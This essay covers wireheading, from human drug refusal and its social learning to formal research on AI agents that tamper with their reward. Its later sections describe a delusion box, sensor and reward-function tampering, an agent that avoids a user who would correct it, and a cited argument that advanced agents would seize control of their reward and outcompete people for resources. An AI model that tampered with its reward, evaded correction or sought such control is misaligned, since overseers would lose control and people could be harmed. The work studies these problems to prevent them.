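de Font-Reaulx makes a claim that would separate his view from theirs. He starts from the fact that reward has two roles in the standard theory, since it teaches the agent and is also what the agent tries to get. If the innate signal for things like food and sex plays both roles in people, then love and science are only ways of producing that signal. If people's acquired goals play both roles, such as wanting their children to flourish, it becomes hard to explain how they acquired them, because learning already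 needs something to aim at.

His solution is to distinguish the reward signal from what the mind aims at, a quantity he calls basic value. The signal is evidence about basic value, much as light falling on the eye is evidence of how far away something is. Reward from an electrode is misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and people can discount it once they know where it came from.

Bayes' rule shows how this would work. Suppose someone tries an unfamiliar food and thinks there is a 50% chance that it is good. Good foods produce a reward signal 90% of the time and bad ones 10% of the time. If the signal comes, the chance that the food is good rises:

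(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Now suppose an electrode produces the signal every time, whatever the person eats:

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

Pressing the button teaches the person nothing about the food, so someone who aims at basic value would have no reason to press it.

If people worked like this, knowing about the electrode would protect them even after they had used it. It would not protect the agent in the earlier example, whose estimate jumps from 0 to 10 regardless of what it knows. The evidence mostly goes against de Font-Reaulx. The woman with the pain implant knew where her sensations came from and still sought more of them, though her pleas to have her access limited suggest that part of her discounted the reward. Similarly, in an optical illusion, a person who has measured two lines and found them equal may still see one as longer.

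de Font-Reaulx says only that a rational agent of this kind would not wirehead, and he accepts that a systematically misleading signal can defeat simple learning. His example is an agent whose basic value is healthy eating but whose signal responds to sugar. So his account describes people's considered reasons for refusing better than it describes what happens to them on the wire.

It is also unclear what basic value is. He says it need not correspond to anything in the world, and imagines a man called Kurt who pursues holiness. We could explain everything Kurt does even if nothing is holy. But unless someone finds a way to measure what a mind aims at separately from what it chooses, we could use the theory to explain any choice by assigning it the right basic value.

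### The objection from planning

In 2023 Turner added a note to his essay that limits its argument to certain "model-free" learning methods, which adjust behaviour after the fact without building an explicit model of the world. People build such models and plan with them. A planner can learn what reward is and where it comes from, so it may also come to aim at it.

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues that this can happen even with the methods Turner had in mind. He describes two small neural networks, trained by the same method, that choose between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. The first learns to choose the left lever. If training stops and the reward is then moved to the right lever, the network keeps choosing left and gets nothing. The second network receives its past rewards as input. After the same change, it chooses the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches,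 even though its training has ended, because it has learned to go where the reward is.

Seth Herd, whose cognitive neuroscience research dealt largely with dopamine, thinks people already aim at reward but do it badly. They imagine a few striking outcomes of a plan and roughly average how good each one seems. When they think about entering the experience machine, the misery of the family they would leave behind is so vivid that it outweighs all the pleasures. He concludes that the more rational and capable someone is, the more accurately they will pursue reward and the more willing they should be to enter.

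In Byrnes's account, people can plan, but they compare imagined futures using their present value estimates, and knowing that an estimate is wrong doesn't correct it. This is how he can know what cocaine does and still not want it. He gives the reverse case of a woman who has always liked jazz but is now depressed. She puts on a record, finds that she doesn't enjoy it and stops listening. In both cases, only experience changes the estimate.

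A commenter who discussed this with Byrnes thought that an agent rewarded when someone presses a button would want the real button only if it was clever, but not too clever. A very stupid agent would be happy with a video of the button, while a very clever one would notice the wire behind the button and follow it to its own reward circuit. Byrnes answered that the video would soon lose its appeal because no reward follows it. The agent would get hooked on the wire if it ever tried it, but an agent that loves the button could understand the wiring perfectly and still regard cutting into the wall as vandalism.

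Branwen's second network is a good counterexample to the claim that such methods never produce reward-seekers, and he accepts that planning methods can also produce agents that don't seek reward. The network learned to follow the reward because no other strategy kept working each time the levers changed places. People resemble it to some extent, since their sources of reward also change and they leave jobs and friends that no longer give them anything. But an ordinary childhood doesn't include practice in abandoning one's family for electrical stimulation of the brain.

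The surveys give little support to Herd's prediction about capable people. Professional philosophers, who have presumably thought about the experience machine more carefully than most people, accept it about as rarely as first-year students do. This comparison is a weak test, because the surveys' wording differed and philosophers may be no better than others at pursuing their own reward.

The fact that people refuse drugs doesn't help settle the question either. Someone who cared only about reward would also avoid heroin if they knew that tolerance would eventually leave them feeling worse than before. The two sides disagree only about whether people would refuse a wire whose effects never wear off, and nobody has been offered one.

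Researchers have begun to look for direct evidence of reward-seeking in AI systems. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI have developed a method for measuring it in trained models, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* reports early signs of similar motivations.

### People who would accept

Turner concedes that most people care about pleasure to some extent. He thinks most would rather enjoy pizza without eating any than eat it without enjoying it, unless they were really hungry. He expects agents like us to have some values about reward, but he expects these to be weaker than our other values because they form later.

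Shulman explained to Patel how such values could form. The concept of pleasure applies to thousands of a person's past experiences, nearly all of which came with reward, so the thought of pursuing pleasure can become attractive in its own right. This effect works against "finders keepers". Sweets get credit only when there are sweets, but a general idea of pleasure could get a little credit at parties, in bed and at the dinner table. Turner mentions the same possibility for an AI that trains on many different tasks. Neither says how to work out which effect is stronger, and the answer may vary from person to person.

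That would explain why some people endorse wireheading even if their brains learn the same way as everyone else's. Raising the weight on reward from 0.05 to 0.2 was enough to change the mother's answer. One commenter who debated the matter with Byrnes finds it plausible that people will want to wirehead after thinking about it long enough. The commenter is holding off for now because good arguments against it might still turn up, and because anyone who waits until they are richer and safer could wirehead better and for longer. Someone who refuses for the second reason is seeking more reward later, but from the outside their refusal would look the same as the mother's.

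The mother's refusal also depends on knowing that one session with the electrode would change her. She has never used it, so if she knows this, she must have worked it out from what happened to someone else.

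## How much of the refusal is learned from other people?

People can learn from others that a drug ruins lives, and so know the danger before the drug has changed what they want.

The mother who was offered the electrode stood to gain 0.5 from one session, and to lose 0.55 on each later day if it changed her. Suppose she puts the probability of that change at p, has 10,000 days ahead of her, and cares about each of them as much as she does about today. Her expected loss is then p × 0.55 × 10,000, or 5,500p. This exceeds 0.5 once p is more than about 1 in 11,000, so even a rumour she barely believes would be enough to stop her. Most people care less about days that are further away, so a warning would need to be more convincing to stop them.

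Seeing something happen to another person may be more convincing than hearing about it. In 2004 Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps taught volunteers to fear a picture of a face. Some received mild shocks when it appeared, some watched another person receive them, and some were only told to expect them. All three groups began to sweat when they saw the face. When the experimenters flashed it too briefly for anyone to notice, only the first two groups reacted.

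Copying other people is most useful when harm comes slowly. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon spend several days scraping, washing and boiling bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide. A shorter method removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but people who rely on it may develop chronic poisoning after years. A woman who used the shorter method would see nothing wrong at first, so she does better to copy her mother, even without knowing the reason for the extra work. A drug that takes years to ruin its users presents the same problem.

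### How a prohibition persists

Imitation can spread a rule against a drug, and punishment can keep it in place. Suppose smoking opium is worth 3 points to a villager, but ten neighbours would each treat him coldly for it, and each would reduce his score by half a point. He would gain 3 points and lose 5, so he abstains. Shunning him takes some effort, but neighbours who fail to do it may lose standing themselves. Once nearly everyone abstains, neighbours rarely need to shun anyone.

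The threat of punishment could deter people from wearing red hats just as it could deter them from taking intoxicants. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1992 that punishment can stabilise practically any rule, so it can't explain why far more societies have rules against intoxicants than against red hats.

Henrich argues that rules against drugs like opium spread through competition between groups. A village where half the adults smoke opium harvests less and raises fewer children, so it may lose its land to a sober village or copy that village's customs. The rule spreads because it works, although nobody understands what it does. Fitouchi, André and Baumard (2022), in *Moral disciplining*, prefer an alternative called subjective selection, in which people keep the rules that seem to them to work, whether or not those rules are effective.

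Group competition is probably too slow to explain norms about recent drugs. In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used the rate at which groups died out in New Guinea to estimate that a custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. Customs could spread faster if groups copied successful neighbours, but attitudes to a new drug can change within a decade or two. Such a quick change is easier to explain if people are reacting to the casualties they see.

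### Why people condemn pleasure

Fitouchi and colleagues try to explain why many societies condemn pleasures that seem to harm nobody, such as gluttony, masturbation and drink. They argue that people believe that keeping one's obligations takes self-control, and that certain pleasures weaken it, either immediately, as alcohol does, or gradually, through habit. Anyone who believes both will expect a person who indulges to become more likely to cheat, fight or neglect their family.

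They collect examples from many cultures. Villagers in North India said a man addicted to sweets was likely to end up stealing. The Konso of Ethiopia let only old men drink, because they thought old men had milder passions. Some of these beliefs are about the first exposure. Christians in early modern Europe commonly believed that giving in to lust even once risked a fatal addiction, and Muslims in Zanzibar warned that sex, once tried, takes over a person's thoughts.

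These warnings are mostly false about sex or sweets, but they describe the agent with the electrode rather well. A culture that warns people about nearly every strong pleasure is often wrong, but it may also protect them from the rare pleasure that fits the warnings, including one that nobody has encountered yet.

For drugs, the survey evidence mostly supports the theory. In a British sample, fear of violence explained 23.5% of the variation in hostility towards people addicted to heroin, while fear of infection explained 0.9%. This counts against a rival theory that the condemnation comes from disgust. *Harmless bodily pleasures are moralized because they are perceived as reducing self-control* (Fitouchi and Nettle, 2025) reports five experiments with more than 3,000 participants, who expected people who indulged more in food, sex, alcohol and inactivity to lose self-control and therefore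 cheat more. They also expected a village that relaxed its rules on such pleasures to become less cooperative, yet they judged strict enforcement even more negatively. Some people may still condemn a pleasure first and then look for harms to justify it.

Murray, Amaya and Jiménez-Leal, in *Purity is linked to cooperation but not necessarily through self-control*, accept the link with cooperation but offer counterexamples to the claim that self-control explains it. Somebody who defecates on a grave out of spite has not lost control, and the act seems worse the more deliberate it is. A man who prides himself on never crying may weep with a grieving friend, and the lapse makes him seem a better friend. They think people are judging what a person cares about deep down. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues similarly argue that willingness to follow the group's goals is a better sign of a cooperative character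 than self-denial. Veit and Browning (2023) side with the original theory in *Puritanical morality and the scaffolded evolution of self-control* and describe the norms as a scaffold for self-control.

The grave is a poor counterexample here, since nobody does that for pleasure. But the critics' account may fit wireheading better than the original account. When people hear of a father who spends all day on a wire, they probably conclude that he doesn't care about his children, whatever they think of his self-control.

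Both accounts more directly explain why people want others to abstain than why they abstain themselves. They also imply that few people would condemn a wire that left its users hard-working and faithful. Coffee is a mild example, since many people depend on it and hardly anyone minds.

### When the warnings change

Fitouchi and colleagues note that condemnation of pleasure has declined in rich countries, and suggest that people there trust others to control themselves. If moral condemnation were the main thing keeping people from drugs, use of every drug should have risen sharply as it declined. Cannabis use has risen in the United States, but the share of adults who smoke cigarettes fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 11% in the early 2020s.

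Higher prices explain part of the fall in smoking. If a 10% rise in price cuts smoking by about 4%, then tripling the price would cut it by roughly 36%, but the share of people who smoke has fallen by nearly three quarters. Doctors, who knew most about the risks, also gave up sooner than other hospital workers. David Nelson and colleagues reported in 1994 that since the mid-1970s smoking had fallen from 19% to 3% among American doctors, and from 32% to 18% among registered nurses.

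Smokers also tend to stop together. Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler followed a network of about 12,000 people over 32 years and found that a person whose spouse gave up smoking was 67% less likely to smoke. Imitation may explain only part of that, because couples also share a budget and a doctor. And the warning about cigarettes is that they cause cancer, which would not be a reason to refuse a wire that did not damage health.

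Crack cocaine is a closer parallel, because people feared what it did to its users' characters. It spread quickly in New York in the mid-1980s. In the 1990s, Andrew Golub and Bruce Johnson found that people arrested in Manhattan who were born after about 1970 were much less likely to use it than those born some years earlier. The younger group had grown up watching what it did to older brothers, parents and neighbours, and "crackhead" had become an insult. Cocaine had not become more expensive. But people who get arrested are an unusual group, and many of the younger ones smoked cannabis instead.

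### American soldiers and heroin

American soldiers sent to Vietnam had presumably heard warnings about heroin at home, but about a third used it there. According to the review *Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans*, only 10% of all the soldiers tried it in their first year back, and 1% became addicted again.

The low rates lasted. Robins's team interviewed 617 men in late 1974, three years after the soldiers returned, according to the official abstract of *Vietnam Veterans Three Years After Vietnam*. Only 12% of the men addicted in Vietnam had relapsed at any time in those three years, according to a passage from Robins quoted in *What the Infamous Heroin Study Said*. The encyclopedia entry *Vietnam* reports that in the second and third years, addiction was not significantly more common among men who had been drafted than among men who had qualified for the draft but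 never served.

Treatment doesn't explain this. Recovery Stories' *It’s Not Just About the Drug, Part 2* reports that very few of the veterans were treated, and that two thirds of those who were had relapsed by the time of their interview, about the rate doctors expected from addicts leaving hospital. The people who seek treatment are probably those who can't stop by themselves, which would make addiction look more permanent in a clinic than it is elsewhere.

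Scarcity is only a limited explanation, because most of the veterans said they could easily get heroin in the United States. But it cost more there than in Vietnam, and users generally had to inject it instead of smoking it.

These results fit the view that refusal depends on other people, but the people who matter seem to be those around at the time. A third of the soldiers used heroin at twenty, when the men in the next bunks were smoking it, despite the warnings they had heard at fifteen. At home they were again among people who disapproved of it. Most of those who went back to narcotics had used drugs before joining the army, and they may have returned to friends who still did.

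The history blog Points attributes the veterans' recovery from heroin addiction to the complete change of environment, which removed the sights and routines that had set off craving. This would work even if nobody at home disapproved of heroin, and Robins's figures can't separate its effect from that of disapproval.

Most of the addicted men who used heroin again after coming home did not relapse into addiction. So a person who has learned to want a drug can lose that desire, or at least stop acting on it. This is more hopeful than the example of the mother suggests. It is unclear whether the same would hold for an electrode, because a man with one implanted in his brain would still have it when he came home.

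### Have genes had time to adapt?

Randolph Nesse and Kent Berridge argued in *Science* in 1997 that pure drugs and direct ways of taking them, such as injection, are too new for natural selection to have given people an untaught aversion to them. Drugs that produce good feelings falsely signal a benefit to fitness, and the brain has no evolved way to check the signal.

Heroin is probably too new for natural selection to have made resistance to it common. Suppose 1% of people carry a gene variant that protects against heroin, and carriers have 5% more surviving children than everyone else. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by 5% each generation. Heroin went on sale in 1898, about five generations ago, so the share of carriers would have risen only to about 1.3%. After 200 generations, or about 5,000 years, it would exceed 99%.

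Alcohol is old enough to have had such an effect, and two gene variants common in East Asia may be examples. The ADH1B variant makes the body convert alcohol more quickly into acetaldehyde, which is toxic, and the ALDH2 variant makes the body clear acetaldehyde more slowly. Roughly a third of East Asians carry the ALDH2 variant, and they tend to flush and feel sick when they drink.

Researchers dispute whether alcohol caused the ADH1B and ALDH2 variants to spread. Yi Peng and colleagues estimated in 2010 that the ADH1B variant spread between 7,000 and 10,000 years ago, about when people in southern China took up rice farming, and suggested that it protected them against fermented drinks. David Goldman and Mary-Anne Enoch had proposed in 1990 that acetaldehyde instead protected carriers against parasites. Chance may also have contributed, particularly to the spread of the ALDH2 variant.

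Even a strong genetic defence can weaken when customs change. Susumu Higuchi and colleagues examined 1,300 Japanese alcoholics and found none with two copies of the ALDH2 variant, but the share of alcoholics with one copy rose from 2.5% in 1979 to 13% in 1992. Japanese genes can't have changed much in 13 years, so social pressure to drink had probably become strong enough to overcome the nausea.

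These variants also work by making alcohol less pleasant, and only after the first glass, so they would not deter anyone from using an electrode. Nesse and Berridge's argument rules out an evolved defence specific to heroin, but not a general one. If selection made parents feel bad at the thought of a neglected child, as Byrnes supposes, that feeling could help deter them from using a drug or device that their ancestors never encountered.

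### Teaching people to enjoy drugs

Culture spreads drug use as well as warnings against it. The sociologist Howard Becker interviewed 50 marijuana users for *Becoming a Marihuana User* (1953) and concluded that people have to learn to enjoy the drug. Beginners often felt nothing, or felt dizzy and frightened, until experienced users taught them how to inhale, what to notice and why it was pleasant. Turchin and Denkenberger point out in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* (2018) that shared drinking supports friendships and industries. Fitouchi and colleagues acknowledge that many small-scale societies, such as the Trobriand Islanders of Papua New Guinea, have a relaxed attitude to bodily pleasure.

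Social learning makes people more like those around them, so whether it favours refusal depends on what those people do.

People might also refuse without being taught. Ten of the mice in Geneva gave up the laser untaught, but only after they had tried it and suffered shocks. Most students refuse the experience machine although nobody has ever warned them about a real one, but they have heard stories like the one in the *Odyssey*, where sailors who eat the lotus forget about going home and Odysseus drags them weeping back to the ships. Almost every adult has probably heard a story of this kind.

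### Comparisons that would separate the reasons

The useful comparisons for showing the effect of teaching are between people who have learned different things about the same stimulus. Differences in drug use between countries are not enough, because prices, laws and poverty differ too.

| Comparison | If people learn to refuse from others | If people value reality | If full stimulation is too hard |
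|---|---|---|---|
| Generations before and after a drug's casualties become visible, at the same price and strength | The later one uses it less | Little difference | Little difference |
| Migrants' children and their cousins in the old country, with equal access to a drug | Each group behaves like its neighbours | Little difference | Little difference |
| Warned and unwarned people, offered a device that works completely | Only the warned refuse | Both refuse | Both accept |

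Crack in Manhattan comes close to the first comparison, and it supports learning from others. The last comparison would be the most informative, but it is hard to carry out even as a survey, because an honest description of the device has to mention that users stop caring about everything else, which is already a warning. Researchers could instead compare people who have watched a relative become addicted with people who have only read about addiction.

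Historical evidence from populations new to a drug is poor. European traders brought spirits to peoples in North America and Siberia who had never had them, and Turchin and Denkenberger claim that vodka almost wiped out some northern peoples. But those peoples were also losing their land and dying of new diseases. In *Drunken Comportment* (1969), Craig MacAndrew and Robert Edgerton collected early reports of Native Americans who disliked alcohol or stayed calm after drinking it. They argued that Native Americans learned to be violent when drunk partly by watching the traders.

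### Could a new pleasure outrun the warnings?

Turchin and Denkenberger think societies have coped with addictive drugs so far because the damage either came slowly enough to allow a response or affected only a small group. Societies respond by banning a drug or building a milder form of it into their customs. Both responses take time, and a new kind of stimulation might not leave enough time for either.

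Suppose a method starts with 1,000 users and their number doubles every six months. There will be 4,000 users if the harm becomes obvious after a year, but about a million if it takes five years, and some of them will be defending the habit. The most dangerous method would therefore be easy to use, seem harmless at first and tempt people to increase the dose gradually. It would be even more dangerous if it spread as instructions, for instance for adjusting a medical implant that many people already had, because the police would have nothing to seize.

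The warning is speculative, and many of its illustrations come from fiction. Turchin and Denkenberger consider human extinction unlikely because people differ too much to all take up the same pleasure at once, and most prefer a varied life to pressing a button. They also note that most people never try hard drugs they know about and could get.

A mediocre wireheading device might be more of a threat than a perfect one. People using a perfect device would stop coming to work within days, and everyone they knew would see why. A device that let people keep their jobs for several years while they gradually lost interest in their friends could reach far more people before anyone thought to warn others.

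## When would an artificial agent that plans ahead take over its own reward signal?

An agent that can model the world and plan could work out what tampering with its reward would do before anyone had tried it, whereas most people learn what a drug does by watching or hearing about someone who took it. Whether the agent then tampers depends on how it scores its plans. Researchers have studied this mathematically since about 2011, mostly using idealised agents that never overlook an opportunity. Their results describe what such an agent would have reason to do, which may differ from what any existing program does.

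### A box that alters what the agent observes

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes an agent that takes an action at each step and then receives an observation. Its history, h, is the record of its actions and observations so far. A utility function, u, gives each history a score, u(h), and the agent picks the action with the highest expected total of future scores. No real computer could run this agent, because it calculates that expected total by considering every computer program that could have produced its history, weighted by how probable it thought each one was at the start.

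Ring and Orseau then add a delusion box between the world and the agent's senses. When the world produces an observation e, the agent receives d(e), where d is any program the agent chooses to run in the box. At first d leaves every observation unchanged. They ask which of four kinds of agent would use the box to deceive themselves.

| What the agent seeks | What raises its utility | Uses the box? | Reason |
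|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | The reward contained in its latest observation | Yes | It can set this to the maximum of 1 |
| A goal | Observations that show the goal has been reached, the sooner the better | Yes | It can fake them faster than it can reach the goal |
| Correct predictions | Predicting its next observation | Yes | A sequence it has programmed itself is easy to predict |
| Knowledge | Observations it had considered improbable | Not consistently | Its own fabrications teach it nothing about the world |

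The reward-seeker doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and m its average reward per step without using it. Using the box brings at least P × 1. Ignoring it brings at most P × m + (1 − P) × 1, since a world without a box might at best give the agent full reward. Using the box is therefore better whenever:

P > 1 / (2 − m)

If m is 0.8, the agent will use the box once it is about 83% sure that the box exists, and exploring can make it that sure. The goal-seeker may need far less evidence, because each step of delay halves the value of its goal. If faking success would take 3 steps and real success would take 10, it would try the box at any probability above 2^(3 − 10), or 1 in 128.

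Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments" because they are not full proofs. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general artificial intelligence. Avoiding self-deception this way seems to have a serious drawback, since an agent that seeks only surprising observations has no particular reason to do anything useful.

The reward-seeker also differs from a human addict. It falsifies only the reward and leaves the rest of each observation alone, so it can still see and reason normally. This matters when the environment can alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reward-seeker with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because any change to its program would end its supply of reward. Unlike the current addict in Niven's story, who dies in his armchair, this agent would have reason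 to protect the source of its reward.

### Utility over a model of the world

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) looked for a better design by considering his own motives. As he wrote, he could neither see nor hear his dogs, but he was confident that they were resting in the kitchen, and he cared whether they were happy. He judged their happiness by his mental model of the house. A film on television would give him false observations, but he would use them to update his model of a make-believe world, not his model of the kitchen.

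His proposed agent works in two steps. It learns a model of its environment, q, from its history of actions and observations. It then computes utility from what the model implies about the world:

u(h) = sum over z of P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

Here z is one possible course of events, P(z | h, q) is its probability given the history h and the model q, and u(h, z) is how good things are if z happened. If the agent assigns 1 to the dogs being well and 0 to their not being well, and is 90% sure that they are well, its utility is 0.9.

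In one of Hibbard's examples, an agent can directly observe a switch that is randomly set to on or off every fourth step and doesn't change in between. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly guesses the next setting. If it watches the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. If it keeps a delusion box running, which can show it anything it likes, it can't see the switch and averages 0.5. It therefore leaves the box off.

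The agent does not avoid illusion for its own sake. It could run the box for most of the cycle and still average 0.875, as long as it looked at the switch after each random change. Nozick's view was similar, since he objected to a life in the experience machine but not to an occasional visit. Hibbard also notes that in a perfectly predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would lose nothing by never looking again.

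In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard explains why he does not become a methamphetamine addict. Using his model of the world, he predicts that addiction would change his motives, so that he would stop valuing his health and his relationships with his wife and others close to him. He cares about these now, so he reasons the same way as the mother who refused the electrode.

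Hibbard's methamphetamine example differs from the reasoning about the switch because the drug would change what he wants, even if he still saw the world accurately, whereas the box would give the agent false information. His 2012 paper covers this case with a separate proof that an agent won't replace its utility function, because it judges any replacement by its current one. The proof assumes that nothing in the environment can read or change the agent's program, and that the agent changes itself only for a definite improvement. It applies to any utility function, so an agent that values only reward would also keep that utility function.

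Hibbard shows that his agent avoids the delusion box in two simple examples, but doesn't prove that it does so in general. His design also requires someone to describe what the agent should value, and the description has to match something in the model the agent later learns. For example, an agent meant to keep a man called John Smith healthy has to recognise both John Smith and health.

### Reward as evidence

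Writing down a utility function for a task like "make people happy" may be impossible. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes that the agent learn the function from reward instead. A reward is then evidence of how good the agent's owner thinks the situation is. But this alone doesn't stop wireheading, because an agent that seeks a high score has a reason to fake the evidence.

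They give the example of a chess program that isn't sure what its owner wants.

| What the owner might want | Probability | Value of a neutral position | Value of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| To see the program win | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| To see the program lose | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the program considers losing on purpose and setting its reward sensor to read 1. If it treats the altered reading as genuine evidence of what its owner wants, it will conclude that the owner wanted it to lose, since only then could a loss be worth 1. It therefore gives this plan a value of 1, compared with 0 for a neutral position, and chooses to lose and tamper with the sensor.

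Everitt and Hutter prevent this with a constraint. Let s be a situation that an action might lead to, and r a reward the agent might observe there. B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will observe r in that situation, allowing for any tampering. C(r | s) is the probability, on its present beliefs about what the owner wants, that the situation is really worth r. The agent may take an action only if, for every reward and every situation the action might lead to:

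B(r | s) = C(r | s)

If the sensor is rigged to read 1, the agent is certain to observe a reward of 1 after losing, so B is 1. But the agent assigns only a 1/3 probability to losing being worth 1, so C is 1/3 and the plan is forbidden. Losing with an unaltered sensor is allowed, but its expected value is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) considers an agent that treats reward as evidence of what its owner wants. The agent may take only actions for which the reward it expects matches the reward implied by its current beliefs about what the owner wants. The paper proves that the expected value of a permitted action depends only on those beliefs and the situation the agent brings about, so the agent gains nothing by altering the reward. It can still learn from the reward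 it receives. In the same way, deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether there is milk inside, but seeing milk should.

The main attraction of the constraint is that designers don't have to list every action that counts as wireheading. It removes the reason to tamper but doesn't forbid all tampering. For example, a sensor stuck at 0 would pass the test in the neutral position, where both possible owners give a reward of 0.

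Everitt and Hutter tested the idea in a simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four conditions of the reward sensor: honest, reversed, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. A standard agent always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at 3, the maximum. The constrained agent first used two states known to have an honest sensor to work out how probable each of ten utility functions was. Under most settings, only states with an honest sensor then passed its test.

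The simulation mainly confirms the algebra. Each agent took a single action, which moved it directly to whichever state it chose, and received one reward. The constrained agent also needed those two honest states to begin with, and a designer might find it hard to guarantee even those for a system in the real world.

### Altering the reward function or its input

In many systems, a program called the reward function computes the reward from information about the world. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt et al., revised 2021) distinguishes altering this program from feeding it false information. A driverless car would be feeding it false information if it exploited a fault in its satellite receiver that made it appear to have arrived. The delusion box and Nozick's experience machine also falsify the input. An electrode in the brain is closer to altering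 the function, because it produces reward regardless of what the person senses.

Everitt and his colleagues analyse both with diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from its actions, through that thing, to the reward it is trying to increase. Without such a chain, making the agent cleverer won't create the incentive, and even with one, the incentive may not exist.

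A standard agent has a chain of this kind running through its future reward function. Write R(s; θ) for the reward in state s when the reward function has settings θ. At time k, the agent tries to maximise the sum of R(s_t; θ_t) over later times t, where s_t and θ_t are the state and settings at time t. It can increase this sum by changing the settings. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 that an agent should judge future states by its present reward function. It then maximises the sum of R(s_t; θ_k), where θ_k are the settings at time k, so changing the settings later can't increase the reward it counts for a given state.

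The example is a small grid containing a diamond, two rocks and a goal area. The designers want the diamond in the goal area, but have accidentally set the reward to +1 for each rock there and −1 for the diamond. The agent can flip either setting by stepping on a tile. If it passes the user, the user corrects both settings. The scores below count one step after delivery.

| Plan | Score by the settings then in force | Score by the present settings |
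|---|---|---|
| Deliver both rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Flip the diamond setting to +1, then deliver everything | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Visit the user, then deliver the diamond | 1 | −1 |

The standard agent flips the setting because doing so earns it a reward of 3. The agent that judges outcomes by its current settings delivers the rocks and leaves the tiles alone. It doesn't wirehead, but it also avoids the user, who would have corrected the mistake. Like the mother, it avoids something that would change what it pursues.

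Everitt and his colleagues therefore describe another version, which judges outcomes by its present settings but plans as if it would always follow them, whatever happened. This agent expects to keep delivering rocks after meeting the user, so it has no reason to avoid the meeting. Once the user corrects it, it delivers the diamond. But it also has no reason to protect its settings from accidents.

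A mother who planned like this would accept the electrode for one evening because she would ignore what it would do to her afterward. The foresight that protects people from drugs would make a machine resist correction, so designers can't simply copy it.

An agent that judges plans by its present reward function may still falsify that function's input. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and its present reward function counts them as diamonds. To prevent this, the paper adopts Hibbard's idea of computing reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. A design needs both features to remove the incentives to tamper with the reward function and with its input.

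| | Judges by the reward function it will have later | Judges by its present reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Reward depends on what it observes | Reason to fake observations and to alter the function | Reason to fake observations |
| Reward depends on its model of the world | Reason to alter the function | Reason for neither |

These results depend on further assumptions. For example, the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If people could inspect it, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it was willing to cooperate. The reward function must also read the agent's beliefs correctly, which could be very difficult if they are stored in a neural network.

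### The argument that advanced agents would intervene

So far the designer has decided how the agent scores its plans. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an agent that must instead learn its goal from what it observes. They argue that it can never distinguish the message that carries the reward from what the message refers to. If people send a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that they were pleased by sending the reward, and no observation can refute this.

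In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter imagine a magic box that displays a number showing how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. All the agent's experience fits both the hypothesis that reward equals the number on the box and the hypothesis that it equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. It will receive the number on the paper as reward, which rules out the first hypothesis, and will then try to maximise the number the camera sees.

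An agent might run this test even if it thought the camera hypothesis very unlikely. Suppose it gives the hypothesis a probability of 1%, the box usually shows 0.4, and the agent has 10,000 steps left. If the hypothesis is true, a piece of paper marked 1 would gain it 0.6 on each step. The expected gain is 0.01 × 0.6 × 10,000 = 60 points, and the agent loses at most 1 point on the step it uses for the test. A faint suspicion is therefore enough reason for this agent to experiment, whereas a rumour was enough reason for the mother to stay away from the electrode.

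The full argument makes six assumptions, paraphrased here:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of hypotheses about how its environment works.
2. When it is uncertain, it weighs the costs and benefits of finding out, and acts accordingly.
3. It has no strong initial bias towards the goal that its designers intended and against the goal of controlling the signal.
4. Testing which goal is correct costs little by the standards of either.
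5. If no theoretical argument rules out a feat, an agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four lead to an agent that tries to control its reward, and the other two to one that succeeds against human opposition. The agent would also want to keep the reward coming for as long as possible, and any extra energy might make its position slightly safer. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* concludes that the agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

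Critics argue, for the reasons Turner gives, that the agent need not pursue reward at all. A monk may believe that a narcotic would feel better than any meditation and still not take it, because he knows it would change what he seeks. Cohen replied that an agent will behave as the paper predicts, whatever its reasons for pursuing reward, if it keeps refining its idea of success to match the rewards it receives. That seems right, but the monk doesn't judge success by the rewards he receives. Cohen also regrets that the first assumption doesn't make clear that the agent will think about where its reward comes from.

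The monk example also casts doubt on the fourth assumption. Cohen's agent can run its test by putting a piece of paper in front of a camera, and the test changes only its beliefs. If rewards also change what an agent wants, the test might leave it with a different goal, and an agent that foresaw this could see the test as a serious risk to its current goal.

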